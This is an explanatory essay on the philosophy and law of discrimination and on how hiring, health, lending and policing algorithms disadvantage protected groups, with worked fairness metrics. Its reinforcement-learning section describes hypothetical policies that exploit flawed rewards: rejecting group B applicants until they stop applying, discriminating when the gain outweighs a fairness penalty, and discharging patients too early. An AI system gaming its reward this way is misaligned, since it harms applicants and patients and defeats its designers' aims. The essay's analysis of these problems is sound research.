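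The irrelevance of race to the job may not fully explain why race is protected and talent isn't. Race is sometimes relevant to profit, for example when a restaurant's customers are racist, and the law still forbids the owner to act on it. Relevance is an even weaker test for learning systems. Wachter imagines a system that finds a correlation between liking the colour green and repaying loans. If "relevant" only means "helps to predict the outcome", almost any feature could qualify, including race.

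### Disrespect, harm and freedom

Other explanations start from what discrimination does to its victim. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination* (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2026) uses a case to distinguish between them. A man fires a woman because he dislikes women, and she soon finds a better-paid job. Nobody else ever learns his motive, and the firing doesn't affect the position of women generally. Many people still feel that he wronged her, even though it's hard to find anyone who is worse off.

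Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. On this view, respecting people as equals means finding out how a decision affects their interests and giving those interests the same weight as anybody else's. An employer who discounts a woman's interests because she is a woman fails to respect her, whether or not he also hates women.

One objection is that motives matter to how we judge a person, not to whether the act was permissible. Someone who saves a drowning swimmer in hope of a reward has still acted permissibly. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known recent defender of this distinction, makes an exception for discrimination. Employers may dismiss people for many reasons, so only the sexist reason seems to make this dismissal wrong. The exception accounts for this case, though critics could fairly call it ad hoc.

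A trained model doesn't deliberate about anyone's interests, so on Eidelson's account it cannot disrespect anyone. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) makes a similar point about disparate treatment in US law, since an algorithm has no intent of its own. But the people who build and use the model do have intentions, and they can also be careless. Sophia Moreau, a legal philosopher, argues that indirect discrimination is a form of negligence, because someone who imposes a neutral rule without properly considering its effect on a disadvantaged group treats that group's interests as less important than their own. A firm that never checked whether its screening program rejected more women than men would be open to this charge, even if nobody there thought badly of women.

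Law professor Deborah Hellman proposed a different test in a 2008 book. She argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it demeans them depends on what the act publicly means, not on what anyone was thinking. Employers have a long history of treating women as inferior, so sorting workers by sex is insulting in a way that sorting them by the number of syllables in their names is not.

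Critics reply that an act's meaning alone cannot make it wrong. If a tourist unknowingly uses a slur and nobody is hurt, it is hard to say what the tourist did wrong, which suggests that the wrong lies in harm or bad attitudes. Andrea Sangiovanni, another philosopher, answers that some harms exist only because of what an act means. If an employer holds a woman's sex against her, it becomes harder for her to value that part of herself.

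This account is difficult to apply to a machine because a meaning needs someone to understand it. Everyone understands a sign that reads "no women", but few people could interpret one weight among thousands in a hiring model. Hellman accepts that indirect discrimination is far less likely to demean people, so her account gives a much clearer reason to condemn a program that openly marks women down than one that penalises career gaps.

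The harm account, which Lippert-Rasmussen has defended, holds that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, particularly people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and because many small acts add up. It doesn't depend on the discriminator's attitudes or on what the act means. The secret firing is an obvious problem for this account. Lippert-Rasmussen responds that the man has a bad character but may not have done anything impermissible. Richard Arneson responds that the man broke a rule that does more good if everyone follows it without exception, since people are poor judges of when their own discrimination is harmless.

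Another objection to the harm account is that one employer contributes too little to a group's disadvantage to matter. This objection is much weaker when a single supplier's software screens applicants for hundreds of employers. The harm account therefore suits machines well in most respects. However, in *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the standard cases, and doubts that any single account will cover every case.

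Moreau agrees that discrimination can wrong people in more than one way. It can keep a group in a lower position, deny people basic goods, or take away *deliberative freedom*, Moreau's term for the freedom to decide where to work, where to live or how to dress without always having to treat one's race or sex as a disadvantage. A woman who wonders how to disguise her maternity leave on a résumé has lost some of this freedom, even if she gets the interview, and so has a 58-year-old man who deletes the date of his degree.

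The right to this freedom is limited where it would burden others too heavily, and Moreau gives most weight to cases in which the obstacle comes from other people's assumptions. Critics say that people feel their sex or race weighing on every decision only because society already treats their group as inferior, which would make the loss of freedom a symptom of that treatment and not a separate wrong. Moreau replies that each wrong can occur without the others. A program that has no attitudes can still cause the loss of freedom if applicants expect it to penalize them for the attribute. If they don't know what the program screens for, they may worry about everything on their résumé.

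### The standing of groups

The explanations so far mostly concern the individual applicant. Owen Fiss, an American legal scholar, argued in 1976 that courts should ask whether a practice "aggravates (or perpetuates?) the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". Tarunabh Khaitan argues more broadly that anti-discrimination law aims to reduce "pervasive, abiding, and substantial relative disadvantage" between groups defined by either a morally irrelevant trait, like ethnicity, or a valuable choice, like religion. Khaitan's account handles the awkward cases better than the argument from responsibility. It includes religion and leaves out eye colour, because people with green eyes are not a disadvantaged group.

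Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, explains why inequality that follows race or sex is worse than the same amount spread at random. If employers expect few women to have trained as engineers, they hire fewer women. Girls notice and fewer of them train, so the employers' expectation comes true. Where a disadvantaged group also lives apart from others, as many Black Americans do, its members have fewer friends and relatives who can help them find work. Stigma then makes the rest of society less sympathetic to the group's disadvantage.

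Eidelson argues that inequality that follows race or sex does serious damage, and that accurate selection on merit tends to reproduce it because people who had worse opportunities will on average have weaker qualifications. Even a program that picked the best candidates with perfect foresight would therefore be a cause for concern.

Real hiring programs add to the disadvantage that some candidates already face. Many disadvantaged candidates who would excel don't resemble the excellent employees of the past, so the programs rate them as less promising. A firm that hires the candidates rated most likely to succeed will therefore choose even fewer disadvantaged candidates than their ability warrants.

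A drawback of this argument is that it treats the individual's claim as almost incidental. On this view, a woman gets legal protection because helping her changes a harmful pattern, while an equally unlucky man gets none because helping him would not. Eidelson accepts this, but offers the argument as a justification for much of anti-discrimination law, not as a full account of what people owe one another. Some discrimination also wrongs its victim personally. Poverty is a harder problem for the argument, because poor people are plainly a disadvantaged group and many anti-discrimination laws don't protect them. Either the theory covers too many groups or those laws cover too few.

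### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

These disagreements are clearest in two principles. *Anti-classification* forbids sorting people by a protected attribute. *Anti-subordination* forbids practices that keep a disadvantaged group down, and may permit or even require unequal treatment to improve that group's position. Balkin and Siegel's *The American Civil Rights Tradition: Anticlassification or Antisubordination?* (2003) contrasts the two. Many practices violate both principles. Racially segregated schools in the United States, for example, sorted children by race and kept Black people in an inferior position.

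They conflict when a system uses race to undo a racial gap. Suppose group A in the interview example is white and group B is Black, and the program ranks all 1,000 applicants by a single score. It selects 200 of the 800 white applicants (25 per cent) and 30 of the 200 Black applicants (15 per cent). The firm then lowers the cut-off score for Black applicants and raises it slightly for white applicants until the program selects 23 per cent of each group for interview, or 184 white and 46 Black applicants.

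Under anti-classification, the original ranking is acceptable and the adjustment is wrong, because sixteen white applicants lose their interviews even though a Black applicant with the same score would have got one. Under anti-subordination, the original ranking is suspect if Black people are already under-represented in such jobs, and the adjustment may be a justified remedy.

Xiang and Raji observe that researchers know anti-classification well as "fairness through unawareness", or leaving the protected attribute out of the model. Researchers rarely mention anti-subordination, though many of their techniques for correcting bias have an anti-subordination effect. The omission matters because US law protects white people and men as well as Black people and women, and many of the landmark cases had white male plaintiffs. Xiang and Raji advise researchers to ask whether they would want a majority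 to use their definition of fairness against a minority. For example, a rule that equalised selection rates in nursing would probably help men.

An advantage of anti-classification is that a firm can follow it without deciding which groups count as disadvantaged, or for how long. But it allows even a large gap between groups if the gap arises without explicit sorting. It can also make the gap harder to find, since a firm that refuses to record race cannot compare selection rates by race.

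Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found that the US Supreme Court justices with the deciding votes had upheld some race-conscious measures and restricted others because they worried about social division. That worry is another reason to prefer changing the program's design over using separate cut-offs, although those justices have since left the Court.

### Age, combined attributes and invented groups

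Age fits the argument from responsibility but fits the argument about groups less well, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. If all firms always interviewed 30 per cent of applicants under 50 and 10 per cent of those over 50, people who lived equally long would have the same prospects over a lifetime. If the rates differed by race instead, their lifetime prospects would be unequal. In 1976 the US Supreme Court relied partly on this difference between age and race when it upheld a Massachusetts law that required state police officers to retire at 50.

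Comparing whole lives works only if the rule stays the same. Someone who is 55 when firms introduce such a program gets the 10 per cent chance without having benefited from the rule at 25. A 55-year-old who loses a job may also not have time to recover. The arguments from disrespect and deliberative freedom concern how people live at the time, so equal treatment decades earlier does not answer them. But as Wachter notes, hardly anyone objects to laws that stop children from working. The weaker protection that EU law gives to age is therefore defensible, though a program that marks people down just for being over 50 still needs a good reason.

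The second difficulty concerns people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem *intersectionality* in a 1989 article, which discussed a lawsuit by a group of Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it laid off its most recently hired workers in a recession, Black women lost their jobs. The court refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. The judge saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women earlier, and told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim separately, alongside Black men.

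The same thing can happen in a check of the example firm's program. Suppose again that A is men and B is women. Suppose also that each group includes Black and white applicants (the figures are invented).

| Applicants | Number | Interviews | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Black men | 200 | 64 | 32% |
| White women | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| Black women | 100 | 5 | 5% |

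Men and women both have a selection rate of 23 per cent, and so do Black and white applicants. A firm that checks only sex and race separately will find no disparity, even though a Black woman's chance of being selected is less than a quarter of the average applicant's.

Some later US courts have accepted combined claims. The EU Court of Justice rejected one in 2016, in a case brought by David Parris, a retired lecturer at Trinity College Dublin. His pension scheme paid a surviving civil partner only if the partnership had begun before the member turned 60. Parris could not have met that condition because civil partnerships were not yet legal when he turned 60. The Court found no discrimination by age or sexual orientation alone, and would not recognise a new category that combined them. A 2023 EU directive on equal pay does recognise discrimination based on a combination of sex and another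 protected attribute.

Existing protected attributes can be considered in combination without adding new ones to the list, but the resulting groups may be too small to analyze. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status make 60 combinations, with about 17 of the firm's applicants in each on average. That is too few to distinguish most unfair patterns from chance.

Wachter examines a third difficulty, which is that algorithms create new groups. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. The Oxford Internet Institute article *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions* gives the example of job applicants who do worse because of their web browser. Other groups have no name, because the program defines them by mouse movements or patterns of pixels. Existing law may cover an algorithmic group that largely overlaps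 with a protected one, but otherwise the group probably has no protection. The EU Court of Justice has refused to add even obesity or chronic illness to the list of protected attributes, although either can be protected if it amounts to a disability.

Wachter finds that the usual reasons for protection mostly don't apply to the invented groups. Safari users have no history of oppression, for example, and people don't build their identity around mouse movements. But Wachter argues that applicants may as well be unable to change these attributes. They can't do anything about an attribute if they don't know that the program uses it, can't understand it, or find that its meaning has changed a month later. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and would extend the law to cover it.

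The complaint is reasonable, but it's not clear that it concerns discrimination. Many writers think private employers are free to be arbitrary, and an applicant whom one firm rejects because of their browser can usually apply to another. The complaint is stronger if many employers buy the same program, because the same people then fail at all of them. Even so, a right to know and challenge the criteria might help these applicants more than making browser choice a protected attribute.

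### Injustice that came before the decision

The inequality in a learning system's data usually results from other people's actions. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways past injustice gets into data. If managers give women worse reviews than their work deserves, the data is wrong, and few people would object to correcting it, since that makes the predictions more accurate. But if a poor neighbourhood's schools are bad because the state funded them unfairly, their former pupils may have weaker skills. Accurate data would then reflect that disadvantage, and the question is whether an employer should do anything about it.

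Hellman argues that employers have a moral reason, though not always a decisive one, to avoid compounding an earlier injustice, even one they didn't cause, because they choose the hiring criteria. Aliyah, an invented applicant, lacks the skills that employers want because she went to a bad school. An employer that rejects her for lacking them adds a further loss to the original injustice. In practice, this reason may matter only in close cases. If two applicants for the last interview place have almost the same score, the employer should favour the one whose score suffered from a bad school.

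Choosing different features may not solve the problem. Hellman describes a lender that stops using salary because discrimination has held down Black applicants' pay. The lender turns to credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have damaged all of those too. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, a study of risk assessment in criminal justice, Mayson (2019) argues that the problem lies in prediction itself, because any method that learns from an unequal past will project that inequality into the future.

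There is a serious case for the opposite answer. The state underfunded the school, not the employer or the applicant who would lose the place to Aliyah, and the state can spread the cost of a remedy over all taxpayers. An employer that accepts the cost alone may lose business to its rivals. Hellman concedes that insurers face the same risk if they decline to charge victims of domestic abuse more, and says a law binding every insurer may be necessary. Many US states have passed such a law. Employers also seldom know whose weak results came from injustice. Hellman replies that they can act on the best evidence available, as they do about everything else.

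Eidelson doubts that the employer wrongs Aliyah. Suppose a chain opens a shop wherever it finds unmet demand, and one new branch happens to be near a shop that is struggling after a robbery. The chain might hold back out of kindness, but it doesn't owe the other shop that. In the same way, an employer that tests for skill would give the test even if every school were good, so it isn't taking advantage of the bad ones. Hellman still thinks there is a wrong here, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

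Eidelson nevertheless agrees that firms should sometimes depart from the most accurate ranking, because of how the ranking will affect the future pattern of inequality. A system based on Hellman's reason would need information about why each applicant has a low score, while one based on Eidelson's would need information about how the firm's decisions affect groups. If a height requirement shut women out of a job, Eidelson would object, but Hellman's argument would not apply, because the height difference between women and men is not the result of injustice.

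In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) propose estimating what each person's data would look like in a world where protected attributes had no causal effects, then training the model on those estimates. Aliyah's record would show the education she would probably have had if her race had made no difference. The method requires a causal account of how race affects education, and people will dispute that account. Someone must also decide which effects to remove, which Bothmann et al. treat as a question for society, not programmers.

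The case against offsetting past injustice is strongest when one firm bears the cost alone, and weaker when the same rule binds all its competitors. Even then, the remedy has to help the people it is for. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its lending criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes, they may be worse off than if the bank had refused them. In that case Eidelson would keep the original criteria, although they produce a wider racial gap in lending.

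## How learning systems come to disadvantage a protected group

A program can disadvantage women or Black applicants without anyone intending it. To build its interview program, the example firm has to decide what to predict, gather old records, choose the features and update the program with new results. Each step can harm group B, and the remedy depends on which step caused the harm. For instance, correcting records that reflect prejudice does little good if the firm chose the wrong thing to predict.

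### Predicting the wrong thing

Every predictive program has a target, the outcome it learns to predict. The outcome that matters is often hard to measure, so developers use one they have on record. This harms a group if the recorded outcome understates what its members need or can do.

The best-known case comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in full in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader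 for data-science students.

The tool did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more, and was about equally accurate for both races. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get different treatment from them. Because their care cost less, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

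The disadvantage arose because the developers chose cost as the target, so predicting cost more accurately would not have removed it. The researchers checked this by training three new programs on the hospital's data, each with a different target.

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
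| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The study's headline figure, a rise in the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. But the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which would not be known in advance. The 26.7 per cent in the table is probably a better guide to what a different target can achieve.

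The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined illness with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested whether developers could spot a bad target from a small sample. Its method, AEquity, needed data on only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of what was available, to identify the least biased of the three targets. However, the method can only compare targets that somebody has recorded.

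Child welfare has a similar problem. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a Latin American country's program for identifying children whose rights are at risk. The program used entry into a separation program as its target. Many children suffer severe violations of their rights without entering one, because there is no room, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of the case. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 but never published it.

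### Records of biased decisions

The health costs were at least accurate. In hiring, the label is often somebody's opinion, and the bias may already be in it.

A cut-off can turn a moderate bias in the records into near-total exclusion. Suppose the firm's recruiters hired 12 per cent of the men they interviewed but, out of prejudice, only 8 per cent of equally good women. A model that can tell men from women will learn those two rates. If the firm then interviews only applicants whose estimated chance of being hired is above 10 per cent, an average man gets an interview and an average woman doesn't. Her chance of a job falls from two-thirds of a man's to zero.

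Testing the model on more records from the same recruiters won't reveal the bias, because those records contain it too. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites automated hiring tools at Amazon and other companies as examples of models naively trained on past data. It adds that the tools' choices become training data for the next version, which strengthens the bias.

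Medical records have a related weakness, since they show what doctors did rather than what they should have done. *Bias in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of healthcare applications, warns that treatment policies learned from imperfect records can pass on existing bias. The remedies it found in the literature involve managing the data better, changing the algorithm and making sure clinicians understand the resulting policy.

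### Proxies

The firm might try to fix its records by deleting the applicants' sex. This often fails because other features are proxies, meaning they carry information about the protected attribute. In a 2018 paper, also in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, Loftus, Russell and colleagues note that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that someone's choice of words may reveal their gender.

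A few weak clues, none of which would look suspicious alone, can together make a protected attribute much easier to guess. If 20 per cent of applicants are women, and three unrelated clues are each twice as common among women as among men, an applicant with all three has a 67 per cent chance of being a woman.

A proxy isn't harmful in itself. A model trained on biased hiring decisions becomes more accurate by inferring which applicants are women, because the recruiters treated women differently. If the recruiters had treated women and men alike, and the target were a good one, the same proxies might add little accuracy.

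Leaving out the protected attribute can also cause errors. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. To comply with fair-lending laws, the platform's model used neither race nor gender. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits, which suggests these borrowers got relatively good prices.

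If, for example, 10 per cent of men and 6 per cent of women with a certain credit history default, and there are equal numbers of each, a model that cannot tell them apart will predict 8 per cent for everyone. Lenders using that prediction would charge the women for more risk than they pose. Coots and colleagues found that including race and gender would correct the errors, but the more accurate predictions would presumably make loans cheaper for women and more expensive for Black borrowers.

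Proxies are hard to find if nobody knows who belongs to which group. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined how DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used three variables to identify students who might be claiming money they weren't entitled to. After concerns arose about bias against students with a non-European migration background, DUO had to ask the national statistics office for figures on migration background. The auditors received only group totals, not data on individual students.

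### Too few examples

A program's estimates are less precise for a small group. If the firm interviewed 23 per cent of each group last year, it has results for 184 people from group A and 46 from group B. With a hire rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for A and 9 for B. The error can favour group B as easily as harm it, but the greater uncertainty puts the group at a disadvantage if the firm treats uncertainty as a reason to reject people, as a cautious lender might.

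A small group also has less influence on what the model learns, because training minimises the total error and most of the people are in the larger group. Suppose that among people who left their first job within a year, the hire rate is 4 per cent in group A but 12 per cent in group B, where more of them left to care for a relative. If B makes up a fifth of the people and leaving early is equally common in both groups, a model that doesn't separate them will estimate 5.6 per cent for everyone who left early. That is only 1.6 percentage points too high for A, but less than half the true rate for B. Collecting five times as many records with the same mix of people would not change the estimate.

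Reinforcement learning can make the shortage worse because it has to learn how well each action works in each state. If 46 patients are divided among five conditions and three possible doses, each combination has about three patients. Baucum, Khojandi and colleagues note in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning Treatment Policies Using Limited Data to Personalize Critical Care* that existing methods often need large patient datasets and are poorly suited to severely under-represented groups. In *Insights into the Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Smith (2023) trained policies for giving heparin, a blood thinner, on records from specific patient populations to show how the choice of data can bias treatment.

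### Missing outcomes for people who were turned away

More data of the same kind doesn't help with selective labels either, because the firm would still see results only for people it interviewed. Similarly, a bank sees repayments only from people it lends to. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of prisoners, since nobody can tell whether they would reoffend until they are released.

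The people with known outcomes may differ from the rest in ways that aren't recorded. Suppose recruiters interviewed women only if they had a glowing recommendation, and never recorded the recommendations. Those women would do well, and a model trained on their results would overrate other women. If the recruiters had instead picked women carelessly to fill a quota, the model would underrate other women. Someone who had only the records couldn't tell whether the model was overrating or underrating them.

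An excellent candidate whom the firm wrongly rejects might still prove the model wrong at another employer, but this is less likely if both use the same vendor's software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent every time, which is more than chance would produce. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87 per cent went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US legal standards. The figure for Asian applicants was 14.74 per cent.

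Those are percentages of applications that went to positions with unequal selection rates, so they don't measure how many people the software wrongly rejected. They also don't show whether the unequal rates came from the target, the records or something else. Still, evidence from real applications on such a large scale is rare in this field.

### Feedback from the system's own actions

If a program retrains on the results of its own decisions, an early error can become permanent. For example, two police districts might have the same offence rate, with each patrol having a 10 per cent chance of finding an offence. If the police, for historical reasons, send 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second, they will record an average of 6 offences in the first and 4 in the second. The next allocation depends on how they use those counts.

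| Rule for the next round | Patrols | Offences recorded, on average |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded offences | 60 and 40 | 6 and 4 |
| Every patrol to the district with more recorded offences | 100 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| In proportion to offences per patrol | 50 and 50 | 5 and 5 |

Under the first rule, the 60/40 split never changes, and each round of data seems to confirm that the first district has more crime. The second rule is worse because the second district disappears from the records. Dividing the offences by the number of patrols shows that the two districts have equal rates. If most people in the first district belong to an ethnic minority, the first two rules expose them to more policing than others for the same behaviour.

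Ensign and colleagues studied this problem with a mathematical model. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching district. If they find an offence, they add another ball of that colour. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and offence rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next added ball belongs to district A is

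$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

The police would learn the true rates only if this equalled $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. The ball counts distort it because the police find offences only where they go.

When the offence rates are equal, district A's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. If A starts with 6 balls and the other district with 4, A's final share averages 60 per cent, but 95 per cent of runs end between about 30 and 86 per cent. Longer patrolling never reveals that the rates are equal. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10 and 11 per cent, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate, although a proportional allocation would give that district only 52 per cent.

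Ensign and colleagues then ran the model on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, one of two districts should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

One solution is for the program to ignore a larger share of the offences that patrols find in heavily patrolled districts. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one district, the program ignores 90 per cent of the offences they find there. This has much the same effect as dividing the number of offences found in each district by the number of patrols sent there. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the predictions fluctuated around the correct split between districts after this change.

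However, the correction assumes that patrols are equally good at finding offences in both districts. If officers search people more aggressively in the first district and find offences on 15 per cent of patrols there, dividing offences by patrols overstates the district's crime rate by 50 per cent. The evidence also comes from simulations rather than from a police force that used the software.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit that shows up in the data, and this then seems to justify giving the group less again.

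### Why a flawed reward is hard to correct

Reinforcement learning can reduce some of these problems, because exploration produces data on outcomes for the kinds of people an older rule turned away. Whether it does depends heavily on the reward.

In supervised learning, developers can compare each prediction with its label. They can also inspect the label itself, which may be a bad one, as the health costs were. In reinforcement learning, no label gives the right action. The system receives only a score for the action it took, and training adjusts it towards the policy with the highest return. Zhao notes that a policy can exploit whatever the reward leaves out and still be mathematically optimal. For example, a reward for short hospital stays can favour sending patients home too early.

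A flawed reward can also affect who applies. Suppose the example firm's reward subtracts the cost of reading each application, and the program underrates group B. Since some people stop applying after a rejection, a policy that takes future rewards into account could raise its return by rejecting B applicants until fewer apply. A supervised model that underrated group B would reject them too, but its training wouldn't reward it for driving them away.

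Choosing a reward is especially difficult in medicine. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup observe in *Reward the Reward Designer* that healthcare, unlike a game, has no natural reward signal, so somebody has to construct one. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) shows how misleading a constructed reward can be, although the study isn't about protected groups. Rhee used the records of 44,894 South Korean stroke patients to test 14 rewards for policies that chose drugs to prevent blood clots. With a reward based on patients' disability after three months and a penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002).

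But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. When Rhee adjusted the reward for each patient's condition at the start, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Similarly, if one ethnic group tended to reach hospital later and sicker, an unadjusted reward would make that group's treatment look less successful than it was.

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) has more direct evidence about groups, from 207 patients in a study on reducing opioid misuse. An unrestricted policy had the highest reward in most comparisons, but it gave more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. The researchers used only a fifth of the data for evaluation, about 41 patients, so the size of these gaps is very uncertain.

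A learning system can earn a high reward and also treat groups fairly. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* tested a program that helped care teams decide which interventions to prioritise for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The paper reported a rate of acute care events 12 percentage points lower than under usual practice, and better results on measures of fairness between demographic groups.

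A policy can still learn to discriminate when its reward includes a penalty for unfair treatment, if discriminating adds more reward than the penalty removes. If a firm subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each unjustified rejection of a woman, but each one otherwise adds 0.6, the policy will keep rejecting women. For this reason, Zhao advises against relying on large negative rewards alone to enforce absolute limits in high-stakes care.

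## Measures of fairness for a single decision

To penalise a program for unfair treatment, developers need to measure how unfair its decisions are. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, cites lists of eleven, twenty and twenty-one criteria. Most of these criteria compare how often something happens in different groups, and four of them dominate the debate.

Suppose a firm has 800 job applicants from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 60 are qualified. The firm interviews 200 people from A, of whom 160 are qualified, and 30 from B, of whom 24 are qualified. In the formulas below, $S=1$ means the firm interviews an applicant, $Q=1$ means the applicant is qualified, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

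*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

$$P(S=1 \mid G=A) = P(S=1 \mid G=B)$$

The firm interviews 25 per cent of A and 15 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.6, so it fails.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take qualifications into account. *Equal opportunity* requires that qualified people have the same chance in each group:

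$$P(S=1 \mid Q=1, G=A) = P(S=1 \mid Q=1, G=B)$$

The firm meets this requirement, because it interviews 40 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group. *Equalised odds* requires the same thing and also that unqualified people have the same chance in each group:

$$P(S=1 \mid Q=0, G=A) = P(S=1 \mid Q=0, G=B)$$

The *false positive rate* is the chance that an unqualified person is selected. It is 10 per cent in A (40 of 400) and 4.3 per cent in B (6 of 140), so the firm fails a test that requires equal rates.

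*Predictive parity* starts from the people selected and requires the same share of them to be qualified:

$$P(Q=1 \mid S=1, G=A) = P(Q=1 \mid S=1, G=B)$$

The share is 80 per cent in both groups, so the firm passes. The same 230 decisions are therefore fair by two of the measures and unfair by the other two.

### Why the measures conflict

The firm could not have passed all four tests by choosing more carefully. In a group of $N$ people, let $p$ be the share who are qualified, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of qualified people whom the firm interviews, and PPV (the positive predictive value) the share of interviewees who are qualified. The firm then interviews $\text{TPR} \times pN$ qualified people. For each of them it also interviews $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ unqualified people, which at a PPV of 80 per cent means one for every four. Dividing the number of unqualified interviewees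 by the $(1-p)N$ unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 10 per cent. For group B, it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 4.3 per cent. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it must differ if the groups have different shares of qualified people. The results then differ too, unless the interviews include no unqualified people or no qualified ones.

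Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races.

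Both were right. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or above but had unequal error rates throughout. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting those rates into the identity, with PPV and TPR equal, makes the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. (Being selected is bad for a defendant and good for a job applicant, so false positives hurt people in one case and help them in the other.)

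Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent turn out to be qualified.
- *Balance for the positive class*: qualified people have the same average score in each group.
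- *Balance for the negative class*: unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. The interview example shows why. Let $x$ be the average score of qualified applicants and $y$ that of unqualified applicants, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to its number of qualified people, so

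$$400x + 400y = 400 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 60x + 140y = 60$$

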